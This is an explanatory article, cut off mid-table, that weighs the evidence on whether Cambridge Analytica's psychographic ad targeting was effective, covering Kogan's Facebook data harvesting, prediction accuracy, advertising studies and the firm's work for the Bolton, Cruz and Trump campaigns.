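# Did Cambridge Analytica's psychographic targeting work? The evidence on effectiveness

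## What Cambridge Analytica claimed to be able to do

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy with British origins that worked for Republican candidates in the United States from 2014 to 2016. It offered to predict individual voters' personalities for campaigns and to write advertising that suited each personality. After Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, many press reports credited the firm with helping him. In March 2018 a former employee publicly described how the firm had obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people, and it filed for bankruptcy within two months.

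Cambridge Analytica belonged to SCL, a British group that had run persuasion campaigns for armed forces, governments and politicians abroad. The group's several companies operated in practice as one. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the group's computers in 2018. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described "Cambridge Analytica" as the brand under which the SCL companies mostly operated. Alexander Nix was chief executive of Cambridge Analytica and also ran SCL Elections, which signed many of the contracts. Robert Mercer, an American billionaire, funded Cambridge Analytica, and Steve Bannon, later Trump's chief strategist, was its vice president.

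The firm's American clients included a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate) run by John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In the 2016 Republican primaries, the firm worked for Ted Cruz and Ben Carson, then moved to Trump after both had lost. The Cruz campaign alone had paid the firm nearly $4 million by February 2016, according to an Associated Press figure cited by the radio station KEDM (2016).

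*The Guardian* reported on the Facebook data in December 2015, but with little effect. The scandal broke in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, SCL's former research director, told the story to *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Channel 4. Channel 4 had also filmed Nix boasting to an undercover reporter about using honeytraps and bribery against clients' opponents. *Reaction as former Cambridge Analytica CEO is grilled by MPs* (Channel 4 News, 2018) includes his later claim that he had lied to impress a supposed client. Nix has since been banned from acting as a UK company director for seven years.

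### Personality as a basis for targeting

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits, the Big Five, whose initials spell OCEAN. Openness is curiosity and interest in new things; conscientiousness is self-discipline and order; extraversion is sociability; agreeableness is trust and readiness to cooperate; neuroticism is proneness to anxiety and distress. Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. Scores usually come from a questionnaire.

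Campaigns can target voters without psychographics by using the voter file, a database built on public registration records that lists each person's age, address, the elections they voted in, and often their party registration. Campaigns add consumer data and polling, estimate who is likely to support them and who is likely to turn out, and send different messages to different small groups. This is called microtargeting, and Nix credited Barack Obama's 2008 campaign with pioneering it. Psychographic targeting adds the idea that two voters of the same age and party who care about the same issue should see different ads if one is anxious and the other is not.

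Cambridge Analytica's showpiece example was advertising on gun rights. On September 19, 2016, Nix presented the firm's work for Cruz at the Concordia Summit, a conference in New York (Kroll, 2018). For one psychological profile, he proposed an ad that played on a woman's fear of being attacked in her own home. In February 2018, the chair of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked Nix whether he was playing on fear, and Nix agreed that in that case he was (*Oral evidence*, 2018).

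*Cruz Campaign Credits Psychological Data, Analytics for Success* (Hamburger, 2015) follows a Cruz volunteer through suburban Des Moines whose phone used the same labels to predict whether the person behind the next door would be a "relaxed leader" or a "temperamental conservative".

However, Nix did not always distinguish between the two kinds of targeting. When the MPs asked for an example of successful targeting, he described a carmaker that learns whether a customer cares more about the engine or the boot space. That is a preference, which a carmaker can learn without knowing anything about the customer's personality. He also said the firm wanted to get away from demographics and look at people's "fundamental drivers", which he said in politics meant who was likely to support a Republican and which issues mattered to them. Competent campaigns with voter files and pollsters were already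 asking both questions.

### How the firm got its scores

The idea of predicting personality from Facebook data came from the University of Cambridge. Researchers at its Psychometrics Centre had run a popular online quiz, myPersonality. They compared people's questionnaire results with the Facebook pages they had "liked" and found that likes alone could predict traits. SCL wanted the quiz data. According to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), the psychologist David Stillwell refused to share it, then he and his colleague Michal Kosinski offered to make predictions for the firm, but they wanted $500,000. Kogan, another Cambridge psychologist, took on the whole job.

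He had something else to offer. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan already had an app, made for his laboratory, which fell under the old rules. That made him an appealing partner, as Phillips found in the *Opinion of the Commission*, the 2019 ruling of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Cambridge Analytica. (The firm never contested the case, so the FTC took the facts as its lawyers had alleged them.)

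Kogan and a colleague set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL on June 4, 2014. GSR was to supply personality scores for people in 11 US states, matched to voter records. The work went in stages:

1. Over the summer of 2014 the survey company Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 Americans, at three or four dollars each, to fill in a questionnaire and log in to Facebook through Kogan's app.
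2. The app collected their page likes, together with the likes of every friend whose privacy settings allowed it.
3. Kogan trained a model on the paid participants, for whom he had both likes and answers, to estimate the answers from the likes.
4. He then ran the model on the friends, who had answered nothing, generally treating a score as reliable only if the person had liked at least ten pages.
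5. GSR and SCL matched names, birth dates and locations against the firm's voter records, so that a score belonged to a voter whom a campaign could find.

The project was large because it included app users' friends. Phillips counts 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million friends, or roughly 200 friends for each person paid. Nearly all the scores were therefore extrapolated for people who never took a personality test.

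The ICO found that GSR's deliveries covered 2.1 million voters in the autumn of 2014 and eventually about 30 million. Early in 2015 GSR added the remaining 39 states, with fewer personality measures per person, and SCL paid it £230,000. This second delivery also showed whether each person had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL had chosen, including those of politicians and celebrities. Kogan maintains that GSR never gave SCL the full record of likes. Phillips found that in the spring of 2015 GSR did give SCL the Facebook data used to train the model, a smaller set but useful to a firm that wanted to build its own model.

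The much larger figure associated with the scandal, 87 million, is Facebook's upper estimate of how many people worldwide had data collected by the app, not a count of voters the firm had profiled. Sources also differ on the app's name. Kogan calls the version that gathered this data the GSR App and uses "thisisyourdigitallife" only for a later quiz with a few hundred users, while the ICO uses "thisisyourdigitallife" for the app as a whole.

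### The sales pitch and the warning

Nix made the broadest version of the claim in November 2015, when the reporter Liz Goodwin asked whether he could already predict her personality. He said yes and added, "We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States," which Miller (2015) used as a headline. The firm claimed on its website to have 5,000 data points on every voter, which the ICO later thought may have been an exaggeration. KEDM also quotes Nix as saying that persuading someone to vote for a candidate "is really very similar to" keeping boys and young men in Indonesia out of al-Qaida, a kind of work SCL sold to governments.

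Another claim was that a computer could predict someone's behaviour from ten likes better than a colleague could, from 70 better than a friend, from 150 better than a parent and from 300 better than a spouse. An MP told Nix that he had made this claim for his own company at a marketing conference in 2017. Nix denied it and said the words were an academic's. The comparison came from research on predicting the traits of volunteers who had taken the Cambridge quiz. That research did not test the scores the firm had bought or any advertisement.

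Nix mostly offered his clients' success as proof. Cruz had begun as one candidate in a crowded field, and by December 2015 he was leading in Iowa. His staff told Hamburger that psychological profiling had helped to put him there. It may have helped, but Cruz also had a strong following among evangelical Christians and a large volunteer organisation. Without a comparable campaign that didn't use the personality scores, his rise in the polls can't show whether profiling contributed.

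Wylie made much the same claim, but as a warning. In his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* of May 2018, he testified that the firm looked for "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" in parts of the population and targeted them with material meant to bring out neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. In March, he had told the British Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that people who score high on both openness and neuroticism are more prone to conspiracy theories, because they are willing to consider odd ideas and anxious enough to keep clicking. He said the firm could find such people in its data and surround them online with stories that the television news did not carry. They would adopt the idea first, and it would then spread to others.

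As evidence, he gave the senators research on profiling from journals such as the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and a patent application by Facebook for a way of working out users' personalities from their activity. The patent application shows that Facebook thought the inference worth protecting, but it doesn't show whether anyone can use it to change a vote. The research deserves more weight, but it describes other people's models and experiments.

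Wylie told the MPs that he had seen online ads placed by AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor that worked closely with SCL, achieve "conversion" rates of 5 to 7 percent, and once 10 percent, where 1 or 2 percent is common. A conversion means that someone who saw the ad then took an action such as donating, signing up or attending an event. These rates are good for an advertiser but poor evidence of persuasion, because people who donate to a campaign after seeing its ad very often liked the candidate already. Wylie gave no figure for similar people who saw a different ad or none, and he did not say how much of the success was due to personality scores. He was sometimes more careful than the headlines about him, telling the committee that "It is not magic" and that some candidates cannot be sold.

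Neither man is an ideal witness. Wylie left in 2014, before the presidential race, and told the Senate that he never worked directin the firm's American campaigns. Wylie called Kogan's data the firm's "foundational dataset". Nix told MPs in February 2018 that GSR's research had proved "fruitless" and that the firm's datasets contained nothing from it, but in June he admitted that the company had received data from GSR (Research Live, 2018). By then some journalists already doubted that the firm could do much of what it claimed. *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (Morris, 2018) collected accounts from Nix's former clients and colleagues, who described him as selling first and working out the details later.

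### What would have to be true

Psychographic targeting could have done what Nix and Wylie described only if three conditions were met. First, the scores had to be informative, so that people the model marked as neurotic really did tend to be more neurotic than others. Second, a campaign had to use the scores to change who saw an ad or what the ad said. Third, the matched ads had to change votes. Inaccurate scores would also make the ads less effective, because an ad written for anxious people would be wasted on calm people the model had misjudged, and might even backfire. There is reason to doubt that the first two conditions were met. Kogan himself has called the scores highly inaccurate, and Nix told MPs that the Trump campaign did not use psychographics.

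People arguing about the firm also tend to confuse four claims: that campaigns used the personality scores, that the scores worked better than ordinary targeting, that the firm's advertising moved some votes, and that it decided an election. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the next. For example, contracts and emails could prove that a campaign used the scores but not show whether the scores helped.

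Suppose a campaign shows ads to a million people. Ordinary ads, targeted using the voter file, would win over 5 in every 1,000 of them, and ads matched to personality would win over 6. The matched ads would move 6,000 votes, but ordinary ads would have moved 5,000, so matching by personality would add only 1,000. If both kinds of ad won over 5 in 1,000, the firm's advertising would still move votes, but psychographics would add nothing. Whether 1,000 or 6,000 votes would decide an election depends on where the voters live, how close the race is, and what ads the other side runs.

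None of this bears on whether the firm had any right to the data. Kogan's app told its users that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", then collected their Facebook IDs, which link directly to their profiles. Phillips found that Kogan, Nix and the firm added that assurance after about half of the survey participants refused to grant access. The users' friends never saw it. In its *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), the ICO judged that the users' consent was not sufficiently informed, especially for their friends' data. That wrong was done by the time GSR delivered the files, whether or not the scores had any value.

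## How accurate the personality scores were, and whether weak scores can still be useful

Aleksandr Kogan, who made the scores, has criticized them harshly. In an email to his colleagues in Cambridge's psychology department as the scandal broke in March 2018, he put the correlation between predicted and actual scores at about 0.3 for each of the five traits. He wrote that a campaign that used the scores for microtargeting "could realistically only hurt their efforts". The Outline later printed the email in *Read the full Kogan email*.

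A month later, in written evidence to Parliament, Kogan estimated that GSR had been right about all five traits for about 1 percent of people and wrong about all five for about 6 percent. He added that the scores beat random guessing, but that simply calling every person average on all five traits would have come closer to the truth.

These statements fit together and are probably all true. It doesn't follow that the scores were worthless.

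### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the questionnaire results perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that they had no linear relation to them, as with a coin flip. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.3 can tell which side of the average a person falls on about 60 percent of the time, a small improvement on the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. The Outline, an online magazine, described Kogan's 0.3 as "30 percent" and concluded that the model was basically no more accurate than flipping a coin, but a correlation isn't a percentage of correct answers.

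Kogan's figures of 1 and 6 percent also sound worse than they are. He didn't define "right" in his evidence, but the figures are consistent with dividing each trait into a low, a middle and a high third. With r = 0.3, a prediction would be in the correct third about 42 percent of the time, against 33 percent for a blind guess. If the five traits are independent, all five predictions would be right for 0.42⁵ of people, or 1.3 percent, and all five wrong for 0.58⁵, or 6.6 percent.

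Kogan wrote in his email that the scores were six times as likely to be wrong on all five traits as right on all five. Getting all five right at once is hard, and blind guessing under the same scheme would be wrong on all five 32 times as often as it was right on all five.

### The age example

Kogan used age as an analogy to explain the accuracy of his personality model to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in April 2018. The average American, he said, is 41. Someone who guessed Americans' ages at random would be off by about 27 years, and someone who guessed 41 for everybody would be off by about 19. A model as accurate as his personality model would be off by 18 years, but it would label most people middle-aged. Adjusting it to predict a realistic number of young and old people would raise the error to about 22 years.

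He gave the committee only the results, so the formulas below are a reconstruction that fits his figures. He may have calculated the figures differently. In the formulas, s is the spread (standard deviation) of ages, 19 years, and the error is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Method | Error | With s = 19 and r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | s√2 | 27 years |
| Call everyone average | s | 19 years |
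| Use the model's cautious predictions | s√(1 − r²) | 18 years |
| Stretch the predictions to look realistic | s√(2(1 − r)) | 22 years |

When r is low, a model's error is smallest if its predictions stay close to the average, which is why its error is slightly below 19 years. If the predictions are stretched to vary as much as real ages do, the average squared miss becomes s² + s² − 2rs², which equals 2s²(1 − r). When r is 0, this is the same as for the random guess. Guessing "everyone is 41" gives an average squared miss of s², so the stretched predictions beat it only if 2(1 − r) is less than 1, which means r has to be above 0.5. Kogan's scores were well short of that.

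GSR stretched its scores, as Kogan says in the email, so the scores SCL received were worse than useless to anyone who took each voter's score literally.

But stretching the scores doesn't change their order. The voter with the highest predicted neuroticism before the stretch still has the highest afterwards. A campaign that wants to find the most anxious tenth of the voters in Iowa needs only that order, which it can't get by assuming everyone is average. Kogan's comparison tests whether each person's score is about right, which matters for a personality test but not for choosing an audience.

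### The easier way to do it on Facebook

Kogan also argued that the project was worthless for Facebook advertising, and this argument would hold even if the scores had been somewhat better. When the chair asked what the project had been worth to SCL, he answered, "Given what we know now, nothing. Literally, nothing." He told the committee that SCL had never mentioned Facebook ads to him at the time and had only wanted a way to measure many people's personalities. He said it had been thinking of phoning people and asking them ten questions each.

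For Facebook ads, he said, the sensible method is to recruit 10,000 people, give them a personality questionnaire and ask for their email addresses, without collecting any Facebook data. The advertiser then uploads the addresses of the 2,000 most extraverted. Facebook matches these to accounts and builds a "lookalike audience" of other users who resemble those people. This method can reach anyone on Facebook and uses much more of Facebook's data than GSR's scores, which covered about 15 percent of the population and used only page likes. At the three or four dollars a head that SCL was paying, recruiting 10,000 people would have cost $30,000 to $40,000, compared with the $800,000 or so that SCL spent on participants.

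The chair asked whether the firm could have put its own scores into the same tool. Kogan replied that a list of extraverts based on noisy scores would include many people who weren't extraverts, and that Facebook would then build an equally noisy audience from it.

This argument is partly persuasive, but Kogan offered no test of his alternative. Facebook matches people to the list on many traits, so if the most extraverted 2,000 also happen to be younger than the rest, the lookalikes may resemble them more in age than in extraversion. A lookalike audience also exists only on Facebook, whereas the scores came with names that a campaign could look up in the voter file and pass to canvassers or a phone bank.

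### Whether to believe Kogan

Kogan had reasons to play the work down. Newspapers were portraying him as a supplier of psychological weapons, and he couldn't be blamed for swinging an election if his data were worthless. He was also afraid of Facebook, which he told the committee could "sue me into oblivion". By June he was making a broader claim. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), he told a US Senate subcommittee that there was "almost no chance" the data could have helped a political campaign, on Facebook or anywhere else. SCL evidently valued the data more highly, since it paid for a second delivery after seeing the first, but it may have been a poor judge of what it was buying.

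The figure of 0.3 is easier to check, because many researchers have tried to predict the Big Five from people's online traces. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies, found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) covered only Facebook and found an average correlation of 0.34 across 23 studies. Marengo and Montag concluded that such predictions are too weak for assessing individuals but may be useful for groups. A larger review, *Digital data and personality* (2024), found an average of 0.30 across 42 studies.

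The same review pooled studies in which people judged other people's personalities. The correlations between their judgements and questionnaire scores ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. These results cast some doubt on the marketing claim that a computer with enough likes can judge someone's personality better than their spouse can, although the human judges and the computers mostly rated different people.

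These reviews overlap more than they appear to. Seventeen of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled used data from myPersonality, the Cambridge quiz that SCL had tried to buy. The accuracy of predictions from likes alone also varies. Marengo and Montag report that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 in 2013, depending on the trait, while Nave and colleagues reached 0.17 to 0.30 in 2018.

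So 0.3 is an ordinary result, and Kogan doesn't seem to have been understating it. The scores SCL received may have been less accurate than that. Researchers can check predictions only for people who have filled in a questionnaire, and nearly all of the 30 million had not. The ICO later thought that accuracy on new people was likely much lower.

The firm may have improved the scores afterwards. David Carroll, a design professor who was suing it for the data it held on him, told The Outline he thought it had "continually enriched the model" in 2015 with data from the primary campaigns. He called this a hypothesis and had no accuracy figure to support it.

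### Right about groups, wrong about people

A campaign that sends out a million ads needs its personality scores to be right on average, not for each person. Insurers similarly charge young drivers more because they crash more often on average, even though most of them won't crash this year.

Suppose a campaign ranks voters by predicted extraversion, which correlates with their true extraversion at r = 0.3, and takes the top tenth. If the predictions follow a bell curve, those in the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. These voters' true extraversion will average 0.3 times that, or about half a standard deviation above the mean. Roughly 70 percent of them will be more extraverted than average, so the group differs from voters overall even though the campaign will be wrong about the other 30 percent.

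Kogan accepted part of this. When the committee asked what the dataset was good for, he said its value was "in the aggregate form". He had used it to study whether kinder people are happier. He found that they tended to be happier in Utah but not in New York, which he couldn't have found if the scores contained no information.

A campaign with weak scores still loses most of the possible benefit. If it divides all its voters at the average score and writes one ad for each half, a correlation of r = 0.3 means that about 60 percent of voters get the ad that matches their personality. A coin toss would match 50 percent and perfect scores would match everyone, so the campaign gets about a fifth of what perfect scores would add. It can match ads more accurately by writing only to voters with extreme scores, but then it reaches fewer people.

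### Three campaigns for consumer products

How much that fifth is worth depends on how much better a matched ad works than a mismatched one. The best-known field evidence is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The team included Kosinski and Stillwell, the two psychologists SCL had dropped over their price, and ran three advertising campaigns, mostly on Facebook, that reached about 3.7 million people in total.

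The team used the myPersonality data to work out the average personality of the people who had liked each page, then entered the pages most strongly linked to a trait as "interests" in Facebook's ordinary advertising tool. For example, it used "Stargate" and "Computers" for introversion and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion. One like was enough to put a user in an audience, and the team didn't score anyone individually. This supports Kogan's point that nobody needed his 30 million scores to run such ads.

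The audiences differed only slightly from average in extraversion. Fans of the pages for extraverts averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, about what you would expect from the top tenth of people ranked by Kogan's scores. Fans of the pages for introverts averaged only 0.20 below it. If they vary as much as everyone else, some 42 percent of the introvert pages' fans were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues therefore consider their results a conservative estimate of what fuller profiles could do. They also warn that likes can become less accurate predictors over time. Liking "Game of Thrones" may have been a good sign of introversion in 2011 but a worse one once the show became widely popular. GSR's scores were about two years old by the 2016 election.

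One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Matched ads reached 1.58 million people and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ads reached 1.55 million and led to 152. That is 54 percent more purchases per person reached, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people. Clicks did not differ, which is a little odd because only the Facebook ads were tailored, and the women who clicked presumably all arrived at the same shop.

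| Purchases per million people reached | Introverted ads | Extraverted ads |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted audience | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverted audience | 114 | 144 |

The 54 percent figure compares matched ads with mismatched ones, which no advertiser would send on purpose. A more realistic comparison is with sending the better set of ads to everyone. The better set, the introverted ads, brought 136 purchases per million across both audiences, and matching brought 151, about 11 percent more. All of that gain came from the extraverted audience, where extraverted ads brought 144 purchases per million and introverted ads brought 114, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

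A campaign for a crossword app matched ads to users' openness, and users who saw a matched ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. Again, the gain came from one group. Among people low in openness, 0.96 percent installed the app after the matched ad and 0.41 percent after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched ad, though that difference could easily be due to chance. On these figures, sending everyone the ad designed for people low in openness would have worked at least as well as matching.

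The remaining campaign advertised a puzzle game to the company's existing audience, fans of similar games, who were somewhat introverted on average. A calm ad about winding down after a hard day got 0.37 percent of them to install the game, compared with 0.32 percent for the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" ad. Without an extraverted audience for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the calm ad did better because it suited introverts or because it was a better ad overall. Matz and colleagues say they have evidence that general appeal doesn't explain the whole difference.

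Kogan seems to have had this work in mind when he told the Senate subcommittee that fewer than 1 in 100 people had clicked on personality-tailored ads, and that fewer than 5 in 100 of those who clicked had bought anything. Those numbers fit the beauty campaign, but in the crossword campaign 44 percent of the people who clicked installed the app. Low response rates are normal in online advertising, and matching ads to personality can still raise them.

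### Who saw which ad

In 2018, the marketing researchers Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic problem in a letter to the journal that had published the study. Users had not been randomly assigned to ads. Matz's team chose an ad and an audience, but Facebook's software then determined which members of that audience saw the ad, favouring people it predicted would respond. The introverted women who saw the introverted ads may therefore have differed from those who saw the extraverted ads. If they were already keener shoppers, they would have bought more whatever the ad said. Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign, where 18,210 people in the low-openness audience saw the ad meant for them and only 8,926 saw the other one.

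Matz and her co-authors replied in print that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because each set of ads sold more to the audience it was designed for. If the software had simply found better customers for one set, that set should have sold more to both audiences. The effect also held when the researchers controlled for age. But Facebook could have tuned delivery separately for each pairing of ad and audience, and shoppers of the same age differ in many other ways. A matching effect is a reasonable reading of the data, but its size is doubtful.

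Rerunning the campaigns with a platform's own A/B test, which is supposed to compare two ads fairly, wouldn't necessarily help. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the platform's algorithms can still show each ad to a different mix of users. A clean experiment would have to assign users to ads at random and keep the algorithms from choosing which of those users see them.

There appears to be no randomised repeat of the three campaigns. The nearest later work is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored messages. This makes it more likely that matching can work, but it doesn't show how much of the 54 percent came from the match and how much from Facebook's choice of who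 saw the ads.

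## What the campaigns did with the scores

Cambridge Analytica's clients differed a lot in how far they used its personality scores.

Much of the evidence about those clients comes from a legal dispute. In 2018 several campaign groups complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the firm's British and Canadian staff had helped to run American campaigns. US campaign finance law allows foreigners to work for a campaign but not to take part in its decisions. Everyone who answered the complaints therefore had a reason to play down the firm's role, which the firm had wanted to play up when it was looking for business. Documents from the campaigns are usually better evidence than later statements, although the firm wrote many of them to impress clients.

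### The Bolton super PAC

John Bolton's super PAC hired the firm in the summer of 2014. The contract was for "behavioral microtargeting with psychographic messaging", a phrase quoted in the Benton Institute's *Bolton Was Early Beneficiary of Cambridge Analytica's Facebook Data*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting.

Leaked documents described by Quartz link to five video ads, one for each Big Five trait. All five promoted national security and Thom Tillis, the Republican Senate candidate in North Carolina. The ad for neurotic voters contrasted scenes of violence with a picture of a boy waving an American flag. In the ad for agreeable voters, Bolton talked about working with both parties and leaving a safer world for children. Voters high in openness got an ad about refugees from Iraq and Syria, and extraverts got one about strong leadership. Quartz did not authenticate the documents,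 but the videos were on the super PAC's YouTube channel.

The firm also reported a test in which 34 percent of the voters it had classed as neurotic and shown the matching ad named national security as their most important issue, compared with 22 percent of a more general control group. It reported a similar gain for conscientious voters but none for the other three groups.

The ad may not account for all of the 12-point gap, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Anxious people may worry more about national security to begin with. Even if the ad caused the whole gap, the ad for extraverts might have worked just as well on the same people. To find out whether matching helped, the firm needed to show the matched ad to a random half of the voters it had classed as neurotic, show the rest one of the other four ads, and compare the answers. It also needed to ask how they would vote,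 since someone can decide that national security matters most and still prefer the Democrat.

The firm and its client disagree about who shaped the ads. In its own review of 2014, quoted in the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, the firm wrote that it had given feedback on all the creative work and that Bolton's media teams "took direction well". Sarah Tinsley, the super PAC's director, described a much smaller role for the firm in the *Declaration of Sarah Tinsley* (2019), made under penalty of perjury. She said that another company, Campaign Solutions, wrote the messages and used the firm's "personality cluster data" to gauge how certain types of people might respond. She also said the firm kept missing its deadlines. The super PAC also denied receiving any lists of voters to target, according to the FEC's *Second General Counsel's Report*. If that is right, the personality data may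 have affected what the ads said but not who saw them.

Mark Groombridge, a longtime Bolton adviser, remembers it differently. He told the Center for Public Integrity that the contractors did have to aim different ads at viewers the firm had sorted by trait. He thought the categories were silly and the data "comically bad". Groombridge left the super PAC in 2015 and accepts that people may suspect he is resentful, but he had written to Tinsley in November 2014 that the data had "serious credibility problems", long before there was a scandal to distance himself from. He says he held this view by August 2014. GSR delivered its first scores that autumn, so his earliest complaints may have been about data that didn't come from Kogan.

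Bolton's super PAC paid the firm about $340,000 in the 2014 election cycle, according to CNN (2018), and more than $1.1 million in total, so most of the money came after Groombridge's email. The later payments may not mean that Bolton was satisfied with the work. Robert Mercer, who funded the firm, also gave the super PAC $5 million between 2014 and 2017, and Groombridge says this was why Bolton stayed.

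Tillis won, and the firm took some of the credit, but its work for his own campaign and the state party seems to have been ordinary microtargeting. According to a Bloomberg article by Sasha Issenberg, cited by the FEC's lawyers, the firm modelled which voters would support Tillis, who would turn out and which issues they cared about. It found a large group who cared about foreign affairs, and Tillis began to talk less about education policy and more about Islamic State. That may have been good advice, but a pollster could have given it without personality scores.

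### Ted Cruz's primary campaign

The firm worked for Cruz from March 2015 to June 2016, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ted Cruz camp plays defense*. Andy Kroll's 2018 article in *Mother Jones*, which the FEC lawyers relied on, reported that the firm ran the campaign's entire data and digital operation and had 12 employees in its Houston office.

Kroll quoted internal memos that sorted possible Cruz voters into four types: "timid traditionalists", "stoic traditionalists", "temperamental" people and "relaxed leaders". The memos explained how to talk to each type about Cruz's main issues, such as abolishing the federal tax agency or stopping the nuclear deal with Iran. The campaign used them most before the Iowa caucuses. A reporter in Iowa had seen the same labels on a volunteer's phone at a voter's door. This is the best-documented case of a campaign using the firm's personality types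 on voters, because there are both memos and an eyewitness account.

Cruz's lawyers later pointed to the contract, which Cruz for President's *Response* (2018) quotes. It gave the campaign the final decision on the content of messages, who received them and how much to spend. Even with that authority, the campaign could have followed the firm's advice every time.

In December 2015, Cruz's staff told reporters that profiling had helped him. Later accounts were much less favorable. According to Kroll, the campaign was disappointed with the firm's early results but thought it was too late to get rid of so much of its digital staff. *The New York Times* reported in March 2017 that in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. It also reported that the campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina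 primary.

The Oklahoma result is hard to interpret without knowing how popular Cruz was there at the time. In a crowded primary, a list on which 45 percent of people support a candidate is useful if only 20 percent of all Republicans do. The Oklahoma test also covered only whether the firm could find supporters. Neither the firm nor the campaign seems to have published a test of whether stoic traditionalists respond better to a script written for them.

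Some of the dissatisfaction was about software rather than personality. The firm had sold the campaign a voter-targeting tool called Ripon, but Morris, summarising Kroll, reports that it didn't exist. The ICO found that SCL had commissioned AggregateIQ in early 2014 to build Ripon as a tool for organising canvassing, phone calls and emails, and that AggregateIQ did similar work during the 2016 primaries. Ripon was therefore a real project, but Cruz's staff seem to have bought it before it was ready.

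### The Trump campaign

The Trump campaign hired Cambridge Analytica after the primaries and paid it nearly $6 million. In September 2016 the firm said it would find 20 million persuadable voters in the battleground states and send them messages tailored to their personalities.

For BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team*, published about a year before the Facebook scandal broke, Kendall Taggart interviewed 13 former employees, campaign staff and executives at other Republican consultancies. Their accounts suggest that the campaign did not use the psychological approach. One former staffer said that whenever the campaign wanted to test psychographics, Cambridge Analytica "would get very hesitant". All 13 insisted on anonymity, and some were competing with the firm for credit or clients.

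Nix claimed that the firm tested more than 175,000 versions of Facebook ads, based on personality types, in a single day. Gary Coby, who ran the campaign's digital advertising, called this a "100% Lie". Gerrit Lansing, who worked with the campaign, also called it a lie.

The most telling account comes from Matt Oczkowski, the firm's head of product, who worked inside the campaign. At a conference for Republican data firms after the election, an audience member asked him whether the firm had used any psychographic profiles for Trump. Two people who were there told BuzzFeed News that he said it had not. This is second-hand, but Oczkowski had a strong commercial reason to say yes. In its official statement, the firm was vaguer, saying there had been no time to "dive deeply" into psychographics, which leaves open the possibility that it made limited use of them.

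The firm's employees did a lot of other work. According to press reports cited by the FEC's lawyers, they designed audiences for digital ads and fundraising appeals, modelled turnout, bought $5 million of television advertising and helped to decide where Trump should hold rallies. They also did polling, and some of BuzzFeed News' sources praised their data scientists, who noticed that Trump was attracting younger and more rural people than earlier Republicans had and called this group "disenfranchised new Republicans". If the firm helped Trump, it may well have been through work like this.

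Nix has given conflicting accounts of the firm's work for Trump. In Channel 4's undercover film, he said it had done all of the campaign's research, data, analytics and targeting. In a sworn declaration attached to *Response of Alexander Nix* (2018), filed by his lawyers at Statecraft, he called his boasts about the election hyperbole. He said that, as he understood it, the firm used data from the Republican National Committee and did no psychographics for Trump. He added that he had never visited the campaign's San Antonio office and knew little about day-to-day work for American clients, so his denial adds little to Oczkowski's.

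The ICO, however, recovered material suggesting that the firm had used models "based on the predicted personality traits and other measures" with RNC data. This casts some doubt on the staff accounts but doesn't quite contradict them, since the firm could have run the models without anyone in San Antonio using them to choose an ad. It may also have run them before it worked for Trump, because by September 2015 it already held data from DataTrust, a company closely tied to the RNC.

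The staff denials also don't cover Make America Number 1, a Mercer-backed super PAC that spent the general election attacking Hillary Clinton. Its lawyer, Laurence Levy (2018), told the FEC that the super PAC had produced 51 videos, which Cambridge Analytica promoted online but had no part in making. Cambridge Analytica could have used personality scores to choose who saw the videos, but there is no good evidence that it did.

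### What the ICO found on the firm's computers

The fullest account of the firm's records is a letter that Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, sent to Parliament in October 2020. Her staff had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and had tried to reconstruct how the firm used personal data.

The ICO found little that was special in Cambridge Analytica's data science and saw no proprietary technology in it. Most of the work relied on free, open-source libraries such as scikit. Analysts tried several kinds of model from these libraries on a set of data and kept whichever predicted best, which is standard practice in data science.

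The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO found evidence of what it held in September 2015, although it did not have a complete list. These were the main files on individuals:

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
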